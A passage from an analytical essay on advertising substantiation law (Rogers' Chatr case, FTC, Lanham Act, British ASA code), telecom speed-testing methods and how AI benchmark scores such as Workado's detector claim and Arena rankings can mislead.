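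Marrocco assessed the testing charge city by city. Rogers argued that customers would expect the claim to hold on average across all of Chatr's cities, but Marrocco decided that a "credulous and technically inexperienced" customer would expect fewer dropped calls in each one. Rogers broke the law in four cities. It had run no drive tests in Calgary or Edmonton before making the claim there, and it had not properly tested against Public Mobile in Toronto or Montreal. Its earlier tests were good enough in the other cities, including Ottawa, so the same advertisement was lawful there.

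AI developers advertise one model for dozens of languages and professions. If customers take "fewer errors" to apply to their own language, a developer that tested only in English has not tested its claim for speakers of other languages, just as Rogers had not tested its claim in Calgary before advertising there.

Rogers won a smaller argument about how large the difference in dropped calls had to be. The Commissioner said the claim was misleading unless customers could notice the difference. Marrocco disagreed, reasoning that people may prefer the network with fewer dropped calls even if they never notice the difference. This was generous to advertisers, but a difference can be real even when it is too small to notice.

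The judge set a moderate standard for the test itself. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the advertiser must test a claim before making it, use a method the industry accepts, and show that the result was not due to chance. The test need not be scientifically exacting, and independent validation helps but isn't compulsory.

Rogers also cited what it called technological facts, namely that it had more densely placed masts than the new carriers and better equipment for indoor calls. These were good reasons to expect fewer dropped calls, and Rogers did have fewer, but the court would not accept them in place of a test. McCarthy Tétrault's *Performance Claims* says that Rogers's own policies required testing and that Rogers deliberately relied on the technology instead. AI developers often reason similarly, for instance when they infer that a model must be safer because they trained it with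 a better method. Under the Canadian rule, that inference could support a test result but couldn't replace one.

Rogers then argued that the law's ban on untested claims violated its freedom of expression, since some untested claims are true. The court agreed that the law restricted expression but found the restriction justified, because protecting the market from harmful claims mattered more than letting a company publish a true claim before testing it.

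Both sides claimed some success. Rogers Communications' *Ontario court confirms accuracy of Chatr advertisements* (2013) announced that the court had found the advertising "fair and accurate", and said the missing tests were finished shortly after the launch. That headline overstated the ruling, at least for Ottawa, where the judge found only that the Commissioner had failed to prove the claim false. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Statement from the Commissioner of Competition Regarding the Ontario Superior Court Decision* (2013), the Commissioner was disappointed by the outcome of the misleading-advertising charge but welcomed the finding on testing.

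The Commissioner now wanted a penalty of $5–7 million and a ten-year ban on similar conduct. In February 2014, the court ordered $500,000 and no ban. It said that $5–7 million might have been right if the claim had been false, so Rogers paid at most a tenth of that because its claim was untested but true. Osler (2014) lists other factors that affected the penalty. An earlier injunction over untested reliability claims and the risk to which Rogers had exposed the market counted against it. The new carriers' use of the case to attack Rogers counted in its favour. Public Mobile's chief executive had wrongly told a conference of more than 500 people that the Commissioner had found Public Mobile's network better than Chatr's.

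Rogers' 2010 operating revenue was $6.98 billion, so it took in the amount of its $500,000 penalty in under forty minutes. The court thought that the damage to Rogers' reputation would discourage a repeat. It may, but a company choosing between a delayed launch and an untested slogan could easily decide that the slogan was worth a penalty of that size.

### When a competitor sues, and the British rule

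A company that sues a competitor under the American Lanham Act has a harder job than the Canadian Commissioner had on the testing charge. The company has to show that a simple comparison in an advertisement is false, but if the advertisement says that tests prove the comparison, the company can win by discrediting the tests, according to Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026). This gives advertisers an odd incentive not to cite their evidence, since citing it gives competitors something to attack.

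Britain, like Canada, requires advertisers to have evidence before they publish a claim. Under the industry code set out in the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA)'s *The CAP Code Misleading advertising*, they "must hold documentary evidence" for claims that consumers are likely to regard as objective. The ASA may treat a claim as misleading simply because the evidence is missing.

The ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, published in August 2026, applies the advertising code to chatbots and similar products. One of its examples is a diet assistant that claims to calculate a meal's nutritional content from a photograph. If the company couldn't show that the assistant was accurate, the advertisement could be misleading, or irresponsible if people ended up eating badly. The ASA is more relaxed about vague promises of "productivity", which it may treat as puffery. It also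 notes that the code covers only advertisements, so it can't rule on how an assistant behaves in use.

### One AI claim under four regimes

Suppose a developer's home page says its model makes half as many errors as a named rival, without mentioning a test. "Half" is a number, so a regulator wouldn't treat the claim as puffery. The FTC's *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising* applies the same standard to comparisons as to other claims, so the developer wouldn't need extra evidence just because it named a competitor.

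Now suppose the developer had first given both models the same 200 questions, and its own model made 8 errors, exactly half the rival's 16. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.2 to 1.1, which includes the possibility of no difference. A Canadian judge who wanted to exclude chance should reject this evidence. With 1,000 questions and 40 and 80 errors, the interval narrows to about 0.35 to 0.72. This is good evidence for "fewer errors" on questions of that kind, though "half" is still only the best estimate.

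Here is how the claim would probably fare in three situations:

| | No test at launch, but a later test supports the claim | A poor test at launch, and nobody can now establish the truth | A sound test at launch, but later evidence proves the claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Violation, though the FTC may not sue | Violation | The FTC can act against the claim as false |
| Canada's Competition Act | Violation, probably with a smaller penalty | Violation | The Commissioner can win on falsity |
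| Lanham Act | The rival loses | The rival loses, unless the advertisement cites the test | The rival can win |
| British advertising code | Probable breach | Probable breach | Probable breach if the developer keeps running it |

All four regimes can act against a claim that somebody has proved false. They differ on the cases in the other two columns, where every regime except the Lanham Act holds the developer liable.

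The situation in the middle column is likely to be common in AI. A rival that started testing when the claim appeared might finish after the developer had replaced the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. The rival's own model may have changed too, in which case nobody could repeat the original comparison. Requiring the developer to hold its evidence from the start would at least ensure a record of what it tested and when.

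### The case for putting the burden on developers

The argument for making AI developers prove their claims has five premises:

1. Readers rely on claims about capability and safety, and mostly can't check them.
2. The developer can check them more cheaply than anyone else, because it has the model, the test records and the versions it hasn't released.
3. Somebody has to lose when the evidence is unclear. If outsiders carry the burden, the developer gains by leaving things unclear.
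4. The developer chooses its own words, and can always make a smaller claim that its evidence supports.
5. On the whole, publishing an untested claim does more harm than delaying a true one until somebody has tested it.

If all five hold, a developer should have adequate evidence before it makes a claim.

The second premise is weaker for comparisons, since an independent tester such as ARC Prize can compare two released models as well as either developer can. It is much stronger for statements about internal models or about whether the company followed its own safety policy.

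The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Under a rule like the Lanham Act's, which puts the burden of proof on the challenger, a developer that suspects its model is no safer than a competitor's is better off not testing it. Putting the burden on the developer removes that advantage, because it can't claim its model is safer without testing it.

People will disagree most about the fifth premise. If a new model really is better at spotting cancer, a six-month delay in telling hospitals could lead to avoidable deaths. It is hard to think of a similar loss from waiting a few weeks to announce that a model is safe. The premise therefore seems right for claims that a model is safe and less certain for claims that it has a useful capability. The Pfizer factors can reflect that difference because they count the benefits of a true claim as well as the harm of a false one.

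The argument covers only what developers say. It does not require them to prove a model safe before releasing it, which would be a much bigger demand and need its own justification.

#### Cost to small firms

Large companies can afford more testing than small ones. Economists have long disagreed about who gained from the FTC's original policy change. Sauer and Leffler (1990) found that it made advertising more informative, while Higgins and McChesney (1986) found that its main effect was higher profits for large advertising agencies, and both findings could be true.

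The cost of proving a claim should be manageable for most AI products. A two-person company that sells invoice-reading software can test it on a few hundred invoices and advertise the result. It can't afford to compare its software with every competitor's, so it shouldn't claim to be the most accurate. This leaves the broadest claims to the richest companies, which is a real disadvantage for small ones, though they would have no more evidence for such claims without the rule.

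#### Silence in place of disclosure

This is a more serious problem because AI developers volunteer much of their safety information and could publish less. The British regulator has the same worry about environmental advertising, where companies may keep quiet about their efforts ("greenhushing") to avoid accusations of "greenwashing". It says companies can avoid both if they word their claims carefully and hold good evidence, as summarised in Mondaq's *ASA and CAP Annual Report 2025*.

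That is true, but it doesn't give a nervous company any reason to speak. The most useful disclosures, however, are easy to support. A company needs only the test record to support "We ran this test and the model failed 12% of the time," but far more evidence to support "our model is safe." A substantiation rule would mostly discourage broad safety claims. It can't force companies to disclose specific test results, so it works best beside a duty to publish, like the one in California's SB 53.

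#### Chilled speech

The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* argues that it would have been a mistake to demand near-certain proof of the health benefits that manufacturers advertised for breakfast cereals. As competitors joined in, the public learned something useful about food. The risk of harm was small if the information was wrong, and the gain was enormous if it was right.

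This is a good objection to a rigid standard, but a much weaker one to a flexible standard. The court in the POM case took a similar view of rigidity when it struck out the requirement for a second trial. The Heritage Foundation itself approves of weighing harms and benefits case by case. Under that approach, a developer with modest evidence for a useful, low-risk feature could advertise it at once. A developer with equally modest evidence for the claim that its model won't help anyone make a weapon would have to wait, or describe the evidence without making the claim.

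## How telecom speed claims are tested

A carrier can support a speed claim with drive tests, crowdsourced tests or results from measuring devices in volunteers' homes. Ookla's app data and its RootMetrics drive tests gave different results for the second half of 2025, as they did for the first half of 2026. Sbeglia Nin's *Three takeaways from Ookla’s H2 2025 Connectivity Report* lists T-Mobile's median download speed in the app data as 259 megabits per second (Mbps), nearly double Verizon's 131. RootMetrics found T-Mobile tied with AT&T on speed and named Verizon the best network overall.

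### Drive tests

A testing firm buys comparable phones for every carrier, puts them in one car and drives a planned route. At set intervals each phone downloads a file, uploads another or makes a call, and software logs the result with the time and place. Testers also cover some places on foot. For its late-2025 report, RootMetrics ran more than three million tests in all 50 states and 125 metropolitan areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How Network Testing Methods Shape U.S. Mobile Rankings* (2026). FCC staff have also used drive tests to check carriers' coverage maps.

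The firm chooses which places and times to sample. The phones, routes and tasks are the same for each network, so a difference in speed probably comes from the networks themselves. The typical error is testing under conditions that differ from those customers face. T-Mobile once submitted drive tests to show that its 5G was more reliable than its competitors'. Verizon's 5G covered only small areas at the time, so a moving car kept leaving them, and NAD concluded that the test had measured coverage instead of reliability. Verizon's evidence about 5G in sports stadiums came from one empty stadium. Both cases appear in the digest from BBB National Programs.

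The firm then combines its results into a score. RootMetrics gives a lot of weight to each network's slowest connections, which partly explains why T-Mobile missed the overall award. In 2019 NAD let Verizon advertise its first-place RootMetrics rankings, while noting that the weighting of the tests was a matter of judgement. It would not let Verizon shorten this to "Best Network" without mentioning the test.

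Carriers also pay for these results. NAD accepted that RootMetrics was independent because Verizon had licensed the data without commissioning the research. But it told AT&T to disclose its connection to Global Wireless Solutions, whose drive tests supported AT&T's "best network" claim.

### Crowdsourced apps

Ookla's Speedtest runs when a user presses a button. The app finds a nearby server, transfers as much data as the connection can carry for a few seconds and reports the rate. OpenSignal's app also measures speeds in the background while people use their phones.

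Speed-test apps sample whoever installs them, on their own phones and plans, in the places where they spend their time. This gives the apps an advantage over test cars, which can't measure speeds inside homes and offices. But the testing firm controls little beyond the test itself. A carrier will look faster if its customers own newer phones or are less likely to have other apps running.

The typical error occurs because users choose when to test. Burger, Krishnaswamy and Schulzrinne, in *Measuring Broadband America*, call Speedtest results a "convenience sample", one made up of whoever happens to turn up. They point out that people may be more likely to run a test when something seems wrong, which makes a network look worse than it is. The ranking of carriers might still be right if this affected them all equally, but it becomes a serious problem when one carrier's customers have a special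 reason to test. Crowdsourced rankings of AI models, where users choose the questions, carry a similar risk.

### Fixed panels

The FCC's Measuring Broadband America programme, which published its first report in 2011, measures home broadband with dedicated devices. Burger and colleagues describe how it works. (Krishnaswamy works at the FCC, so this is partly an insider's account, though a frank one.)

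A volunteer connects a small box, called a Whitebox, between the home's internet connection and the other devices in the house. The box schedules its tests at random times within each four-hour block of the day. Before each test, it checks whether anyone is using the connection, and if so, it waits and tries again. When the connection is free, it exchanges data with a test server close to the edge of the provider's network. The boxes run all year, but the FCC bases each annual report on about thirty days of data from September and October.

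The FCC's testing method avoids most of the problems that distort an app test, such as weak Wi-Fi, an old phone or someone else in the home downloading a game. The FCC also knows which plan each household has bought, so it can compare the delivered speed with the advertised speed, which an app usually can't do.

The main drawback is the small sample. The programme had 5,951 boxes in homes in 2021 and used data from 2,488 of them in the corresponding report. It covers only the most popular plans, with at least 45 boxes for each, and for many plans a single box may represent an entire state. The FCC's *Twelfth Measuring Broadband America Fixed Broadband Report* calls the panel a representative sample, but Burger and colleagues say it doesn't reflect where subscribers live.

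Providers also take part voluntarily, so one that expects a bad result can avoid publishing it by staying out. Satellite companies appeared in the reports from 2013 to 2018 but not after that. AT&T stayed out of the data collection for the tenth report, and NAD refused to infer anything about AT&T's speeds from its absence.

Panels typically make a service look better than what customers experience. The box tests an idle line over a cable, while a family streams films over Wi-Fi in the evening. A provider could also give the test traffic priority, a risk that Burger and colleagues acknowledge. The results also go out of date quickly. In 2018 NAD rejected the FCC's 2016 report as support for Comcast's claim to have the "most reliable" internet, because the networks had changed since. An appeal panel let Comcast keep the claim as long as the most recent available data supported it and the advertisement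 named the source.

### The 2017 "fastest network" dispute

T-Mobile based its claim to the "fastest" 4G network on tests that Speedtest and OpenSignal users had run between March 1 and April 17, 2017. T-Mobile averaged 25.7 Mbps for downloads against Verizon's 23.1, a lead of about 11%. Its upload lead was larger, at 12.1 Mbps against 8.7, according to Manatt's *NAD Hangs up on Wireless Carrier’s Crowdsourced Data Claims*.

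With the unlimited plans it had launched that February, Verizon began giving customers lower priority, and so slower speeds on a busy network, once they had used more than 22 gigabytes in a month. T-Mobile had a similar policy, but its limit was 30 gigabytes and its customers were already used to it. Verizon said its own customers' extra tests had a "small but perceptible" effect on its average. It also objected that the data ignored differences between phones, and that people who install a speed-test app are probably more technically minded than most.

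NAD agreed that app tests can be useful to consumers because people run them in real conditions. But it cited the FCC's warning that people often test when their service seems slow, and that tests scheduled at random in the background are statistically sounder. The claim failed because T-Mobile had no evidence to rule out the bias Verizon had identified.

T-Mobile agreed to drop its claim to have the fastest network, then went back on the agreement. It said that NAD had rejected only one month of data and that the latest results still put T-Mobile first (Pressman, 2017, *T-Mobile Gets Dinged By Better Business Bureau For Fastest Network Claim*). Verizon accused T-Mobile of cherry-picking. Controlled tests by firms such as RootMetrics had favoured Verizon.

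T-Mobile was partly right. By September, Verizon's customers had had months to get used to the slowdowns, so the novelty of the slowdowns should have affected newer data less. But newer data would not have resolved the objection about different data limits if those limits were still in place. NAD had not reviewed the new figures when T-Mobile announced that it would carry on.

### How selection bias changes a speed score

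Suppose two networks are identical. On each, 80% of users get 30 Mbps and 20% get 5 Mbps, so the true mean is 25. On the first network everybody tests equally often. On the second, slow users test three times as often as the others. For every 80 tests by fast users there are now 60 by slow users instead of 20, so the measured mean is

(80 × 30 + 60 × 5) ÷ 140 ≈ 19.3 Mbps.

The first network could now advertise itself as 30% faster than its twin.

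| | Everyone tests equally often | Slow users test three times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | 25 Mbps | 19.3 Mbps |
| Median speed | 30 Mbps | 30 Mbps |
| Share of tests at 5 Mbps | 20% | 43% |

Running more tests doesn't remove the bias, and even a million would only give a more precise wrong answer. Counting each user once would restore the true mean in this example because all the bias comes from repeat tests, but it wouldn't correct for slow users being more likely to install the app. The median is accurate here, but it doesn't reflect the slow fifth of customers, and it would drop to 5 Mbps if they tested more than four times as often as everyone else.

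With the numbers above, bias alone could explain T-Mobile's 2017 lead over Verizon if slow users on one network tested only about 1.7 times as often as other users. But those numbers assume that 20% of customers are slow, which is probably far too many. According to T-Mobile's small print in 2018, its slowdowns could affect the top 3% of data users. If only 3% of customers are slow, they would have to test between five and six times as often as the rest to account for the whole gap. Such a large difference in testing rates seems unlikely, which suggests that T-Mobile may really have been faster, though it still hadn't proved it.

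### When crowdsourced data was good enough

Two years before the "fastest" decision, NAD had accepted data from the same two apps. Verizon, again the challenger, objected to T-Mobile commercials that were set in crowded places and promised "more data capacity per customer". NAD thought the commercials implied that T-Mobile customers were less likely to get slow speeds. According to the National Advertising Division's *NAD Finds T-Mobile’s Crowdsourced Data Can Serve as Support* (2015), Speedtest data showed that nearly 80% of T-Mobile's customers got download speeds above 5 Mbps and upload speeds above 2 Mbps, a higher share than on any other network. OpenSignal's 8.3 million measurements from 59,020 users, about 140 each, showed that T-Mobile customers were less likely to fall below 5 Mbps.

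NAD found this adequate, but said it was not deciding whether Speedtest data could support a claim to be the fastest network overall.

"More consistent" is a more modest claim than "fastest", but that only partly explains the different outcomes. A claim about how often speeds are low is just as vulnerable to selection bias as a claim about the average. In the table above, the share of slow tests more than doubles even though the networks are identical.

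The timing of the data matters more. The 2017 data came from the weeks just after one carrier had given its customers a new reason to test their speeds. NAD's account of the 2015 case mentions no such event. The 2015 OpenSignal data also came from background tests, which don't depend on a user deciding that something is wrong, although who installs the app can still skew the results. T-Mobile had OpenSignal data in 2017 as well, but NAD did not treat it separately from Ookla's, which seems a little unfair to OpenSignal.

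Other NAD decisions fit this reading fairly well. In February 2018 it rejected Speedtest data that Sprint had used to claim that Verizon's network had slowed since Verizon launched unlimited plans, the same event that had spoiled T-Mobile's data. Later that year it accepted Ookla data as evidence that T-Mobile's network was consistently fast enough to stream baseball. In 2020 it accepted Ookla data showing that T-Mobile's 5G was faster than 4G, even though Verizon produced a RootMetrics test in which T-Mobile's 4G was faster than its 5G.

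The data must also support the exact wording of the claim. Comcast used Speedtest results to claim "the fastest Internet in America", but the results covered only downloads, and Comcast was fastest for only a minority of its own customers. In 2016 the appeal panel recommended that Comcast drop the slogan but allowed it to advertise what the data did show. Even a large dataset may not be enough. T-Mobile supported a "most reliable network" claim with a report by the testing firm umlaut, which collects billions of data points a day from phone apps, but NAD still recommended that T-Mobile drop the claim, according to TelecomLead's *T-Mobile’s claims on 5G network vs Verizon should discontinue*.

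### Metrics that regulators prescribe

American carriers choose their own measure and then argue about it. Several other countries have told companies which number to use.

In Britain, a broadband company could once advertise "up to" a speed if at least 10% of its customers could get it. Research for the Advertising Standards Authority found that most people expected to get something close to the advertised figure. Since May 2018, any speed advertised for home broadband has had to be available to at least half of customers at peak time (8 to 10 p.m.) and described as "average". This figure is a median, so customers can't tell from it how slow the service is for the slower half, a weakness noted in the table above.

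In guidance issued in 2017, Australia's competition regulator asked retailers on the national broadband network to advertise the speed customers typically get between 7 and 11 p.m., not the maximum the line can carry. It then set up a panel of devices in homes to check the advertised speeds, using much the same method as the FCC.

In the European Union, Regulation 2015/2120 requires home broadband contracts to state minimum, normally available and maximum speeds, and mobile contracts to state an estimated maximum. If a monitoring tool certified by the national regulator detects a significant shortfall that is continuous or recurring, the service legally counts as not matching the contract, and the customer can use the remedies national law provides.

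In Germany, the remedy is to pay less or to leave the contract without notice. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, defined a shortfall for home broadband in a ruling in force since December 2021. The customer runs 30 tests over three days with the regulator's software. The provider has fallen short if any of these is true:

- The line fails to reach 90% of the maximum speed at least once on two of the three days.
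- Fewer than 90% of the tests reach the normally available speed.
- The speed drops below the contractual minimum on at least two of the days.

Mobile customers did not get a similar tool, an app announced by the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), until April 20, 2026. The mobile thresholds are much looser. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Beschreibung Die Breitbandmessung Nachweisverfahren Mobilfunk App aus Sicht des Nutzers* explains that a carrier meets its contract if the customer reaches a set share of the estimated maximum speed at least once a day on three of five days. The required share depends on the type of area and is at most 25%.

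For a city customer with a 300 Mbps plan, the 25% threshold is 75 Mbps. The carrier meets it if the phone reaches that speed once on each of three days, even if every other test shows 5 Mbps. The consumer group vzbv's *Breitbandmessung im Mobilfunk* (2022) had already called for a threshold of at least 90%, as for home broadband. When a 2024 draft proposed discounts of up to 90% on the estimated maximum, Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *90 Prozent Abschlag führen zu Null Prozent Verbraucherschutz* argued that a 90% discount meant zero consumer protection.

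Some leniency makes sense because mobile customers move around and share masts, and no carrier can deliver its top speed everywhere. But a rule based on the best test of the day is poorly suited to detecting bad service. Measuring how often the speed falls below a modest minimum would be stricter and still fair to carriers.

The German approach avoids the problem that undermined T-Mobile's data. It checks whether one particular customer received what the contract promised, so it doesn't matter that people with slow connections, whom the rule is meant to help, are the most likely to test. The same results would be a poor basis for ranking providers.

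### Whether the rules changed anything

The clearest evidence of an effect on advertising comes from Britain. A few months after the 2018 rule took effect, the consumer group Which? found that eleven large suppliers had cut the advertised speeds on some of their deals, and that the advertised speeds of the cheapest deals had fallen by an average of 41%. Basic packages once sold as "up to 17 Mbps" were now advertised at 10 or 11. The rule had made the advertised speeds more accurate, as intended. The lines had not become slower, and the findings give no reason to think that anybody's connection improved.

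It is much harder to show that measurement made networks faster. In the United States, the average provider delivered 82% of its advertised speed in the FCC's 2011 analysis, 87% in the 2012 report and 96–97% in 2013, according to Burger and colleagues. A provider can raise that ratio by improving its network or by advertising a lower speed. Later figures suggest providers did not need to lower their claims. Among the measured providers, the average advertised speed rose from 72.9 Mbps in 2017 to 193.9 Mbps in 2020. The Benton Institute's *Tenth Measuring Broadband America Fixed Broadband Report* says most of the major providers tested in 2019 delivered at least 100% of their advertised speeds at peak times.

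Public measurement may have pushed providers to keep their promises, and the early jump from 82% to 96% in about two years is some evidence that it did. But there was no similar group of unmeasured providers for comparison, and the measured providers were also replacing old copper lines with cable and fibre over the decade.

It is also hard to tell how much the new guidance improved broadband speeds in Australia. The regulator's first panel results, in 2018, showed the big retailers delivering 80–90% of maximum plan speeds in the evening, and later reports showed them delivering more than 95%. But the state-owned wholesaler had made network capacity cheaper for retailers in late 2017, which would have reduced evening congestion even without the guidance.

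In Germany, more than 300,000 home broadband customers a year start the rule's testing process, but only about 30,000 complete all the tests, according to VATM (2024), a telecom industry association. The Bundesnetzagentur says most people realise early on that their line is fine, and VATM repeats this explanation. Some surely do, but others may get tired of running 30 tests over three days. Without results for the people who gave up, nobody can tell how many had a slow line.

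## Whether AI capability tests can support public claims

The 98.3% accuracy Workado advertised for its AI-text detector came from a real test, but on a different kind of text from what its customers submitted. AI test scores often mislead in this way, when a correct number is used to support a claim about something the test didn't measure. Regulators who examine a speed test ask whether it measures what is being claimed, whether it was run on the product people buy and in the conditions they meet, and how precise the result is. The same questions apply to AI benchmarks, which tend to meet these standards less well than speed tests do.

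### Workado's 98.3%

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it to detect machine-written academic prose, using research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told marketers, students and other writers that the detector recognised text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. From September 2023, it charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

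Workado never tested the detector on the marketing copy and blog posts its customers wrote. It took the 98.3% figure from the students' results for academic text. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%. The model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC then made a smaller version of the same mistake. Its April 2025 press release gave 53% as the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" and quoted an official who compared the product to a coin toss. But 53.2% is the share of AI texts the model detected, and accuracy also counts the human texts it correctly classified. If the 53.2% and the 74.5% came from one test with equal numbers of AI and human texts, the model correctly classified about 96% of the human texts, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. The case against Workado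 didn't depend on this error, since 74.5% is still far below 98.3%.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges and paid nothing, but the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 requires that qualified people run the tests behind its claims objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness when weighed with everything else known on the subject. Workado must have this evidence each time it repeats a claim, so an old test won't support claims about a new version of the product for long.

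Workado must also keep the records an outsider would need to check a test:

- the test plan, and the reasons for choosing its methods and measures
- the test data, its sources and the proportion of each kind of text
- how the company kept its training data out of the test
- why the test data suits the way customers will probably use the product
- the statistical analysis, including counts of each type of error

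Workado must keep any evidence that contradicts a claim, including customer complaints, for five years after it last makes the claim. An investigator would find the equivalent of the 74.5% in those records.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to outside testers. The FTC refused because it thought the order already protected consumers. The order lasts 20 years and each violation could cost up to $53,088, but it binds only Workado, and only for products that detect AI content. Crowell & Moring describes the evidence standards for AI performance claims as still in development. Until the FTC writes something more general, other companies could reasonably copy Workado's list.

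### How a correct score can mislead

Test questions may already be in a model's training data, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where popular benchmarks often appear with their answers. Researchers call this contamination. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recounts that when researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, models did significantly worse on the new ones. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes an audit of a software engineering benchmark in which several developers' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions without looking them up.

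*Why machines will still not rule the world* uses the audit to question whether AI has general abilities, which goes too far. Contaminated test scores are weak evidence for or against a model's abilities, and a model that solves a previously unsolved problem can't have copied the answer. The audit is still a good reason to distrust that benchmark's scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most developers neither track nor disclose contamination. By contrast, Workado, a small company that sells a text detector, has to document how it keeps training data out of its tests.

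Tools and extra computation can also raise a score, as they did when Astra went from 17.5% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. A published score can also belong to a system that customers can't buy. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI measured its score at about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computation or a different selection of problems. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, said that the released model was a different one. OpenAI had not hidden the difference, since its original chart included a lower score close to Epoch AI's, but people repeated the 25% figure.

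Developers also choose which comparisons to publish. Benchmarks that supposedly measure the same ability can rank models differently, and *BenchBrowser* (2026) aims to help users diagnose this problem. Suppose two models are equally good, and chance alone decides which one leads on each of ten independent benchmarks. The first model will lead on at least three of them about 95% of the time, and its developer could publish only the results where it leads.

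Even on one well-chosen benchmark, a model's lead can be due to chance, as when it makes 8 errors on 200 questions and its rival makes 16. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

### Whether a benchmark measures the ability it names

Testers cannot measure "reasoning" directly, as they can download speed, so they must choose tasks to stand in for it. Construct validity is the degree to which scores on those tasks support a claim about the ability itself.

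Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About 78% of the papers presenting them defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

More than a quarter of the benchmarks used convenience samples, the same weakness that critics find in Speedtest data. Some reuse questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle numbers that are harder to calculate with.

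The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies built themselves, and reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. Its percentages are therefore rough, but statistical testing would still be rare even after a generous correction.

Arena, which runs public rankings of AI models, provides a recent example. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, its "steerability" score once measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that made none earned no credit. Arena changed the formula on September 30, 2026. Before then, a developer could have accurately quoted its score as proof that its model followed instructions best, even though the score partly rewarded models for needing correction.

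Psychologists have checked for such problems since the 1950s, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their methods to AI. Scores on different tests of one ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) more strongly than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on several mathematics benchmarks correlate as strongly with reading scores as with each other, they probably reflect something broader than mathematics. These checks don't always establish what a benchmark measures. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that, for benchmarks of economically useful work, checks of how scores fit together and checks of what the scores predict lead to different conclusions.

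Grading is another weak point when a model works as an agent, using software to complete a task in many steps. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) looked at five widely used agent benchmark set-ups and found that nobody had assessed their grading in a way that would let a reader convert a score into an estimate of ability. A program that checks whether a file exists will give the same answer every time, but the file can exist even if the agent did the job badly, so a score of 82% shows only that the agent passed 82% of the checks.

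Getting from a test score to an advertised claim usually takes more than one inference. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates these inferences, which go from the tested questions to similar ones, then to a general ability, to new tasks, to another system or workplace, and finally to results that also depend on human reviewers. Each inference needs its own evidence. Reynolds uses legal research to show that a benchmark and a study of the tool in use can both be sound without supporting each other. For example, the benchmark might have tested one version of a tool while the lawyers in the study used another.

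*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that testers publish the results for each question, so outsiders can see which questions account for a total score. They could then see, for example, whether a lead came from twenty nearly identical questions. Publishing the questions as well would make contamination worse, but a developer could release only the pattern of right and wrong answers, or show the full set to an auditor.

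### Voting leaderboards

Arena's best-known ranking, originally called Chatbot Arena, is the closest AI equivalent of a crowdsourced speed test. A visitor writes a prompt and sees two answers, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad", and then learns the models' names.

Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that also ranks players in some sports and games. It accounts for the strength of each opponent, so two models don't have to meet directly. If two models have scores *A* and *B*, the chance that the first wins, ignoring ties, is

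1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, while a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

This design avoids the selection bias that undermined T-Mobile's "fastest" claim, because the same person judges both models on the same prompt and the site picks the pair. But Arena's users choose the prompts, so the ranking reflects what they ask and which answers they like, and they may like a confident wrong answer better than a dull correct one.

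Voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) concludes that they have risen, using the fact that many Arena models are fixed versions. A ranking may still hold, because each voter applies the same standard to both answers. But a claim about how often users are satisfied would go out of date even if the model stayed the same.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, made the strongest criticism. It found that some companies tested many unnamed versions of a model on Arena before release. Meta tested 27 in the months before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 over the same period. The companies could then publish one version, and the scores of the others stayed private.

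Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies, but they also ran experiments on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

They also argued that Arena's data gives the biggest companies an advantage. Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of it. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

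Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It correctly pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the four places between them could be due to chance. It also objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions marked by a language model, with no human votes. That is a fair point against applying the training result directly to Arena.

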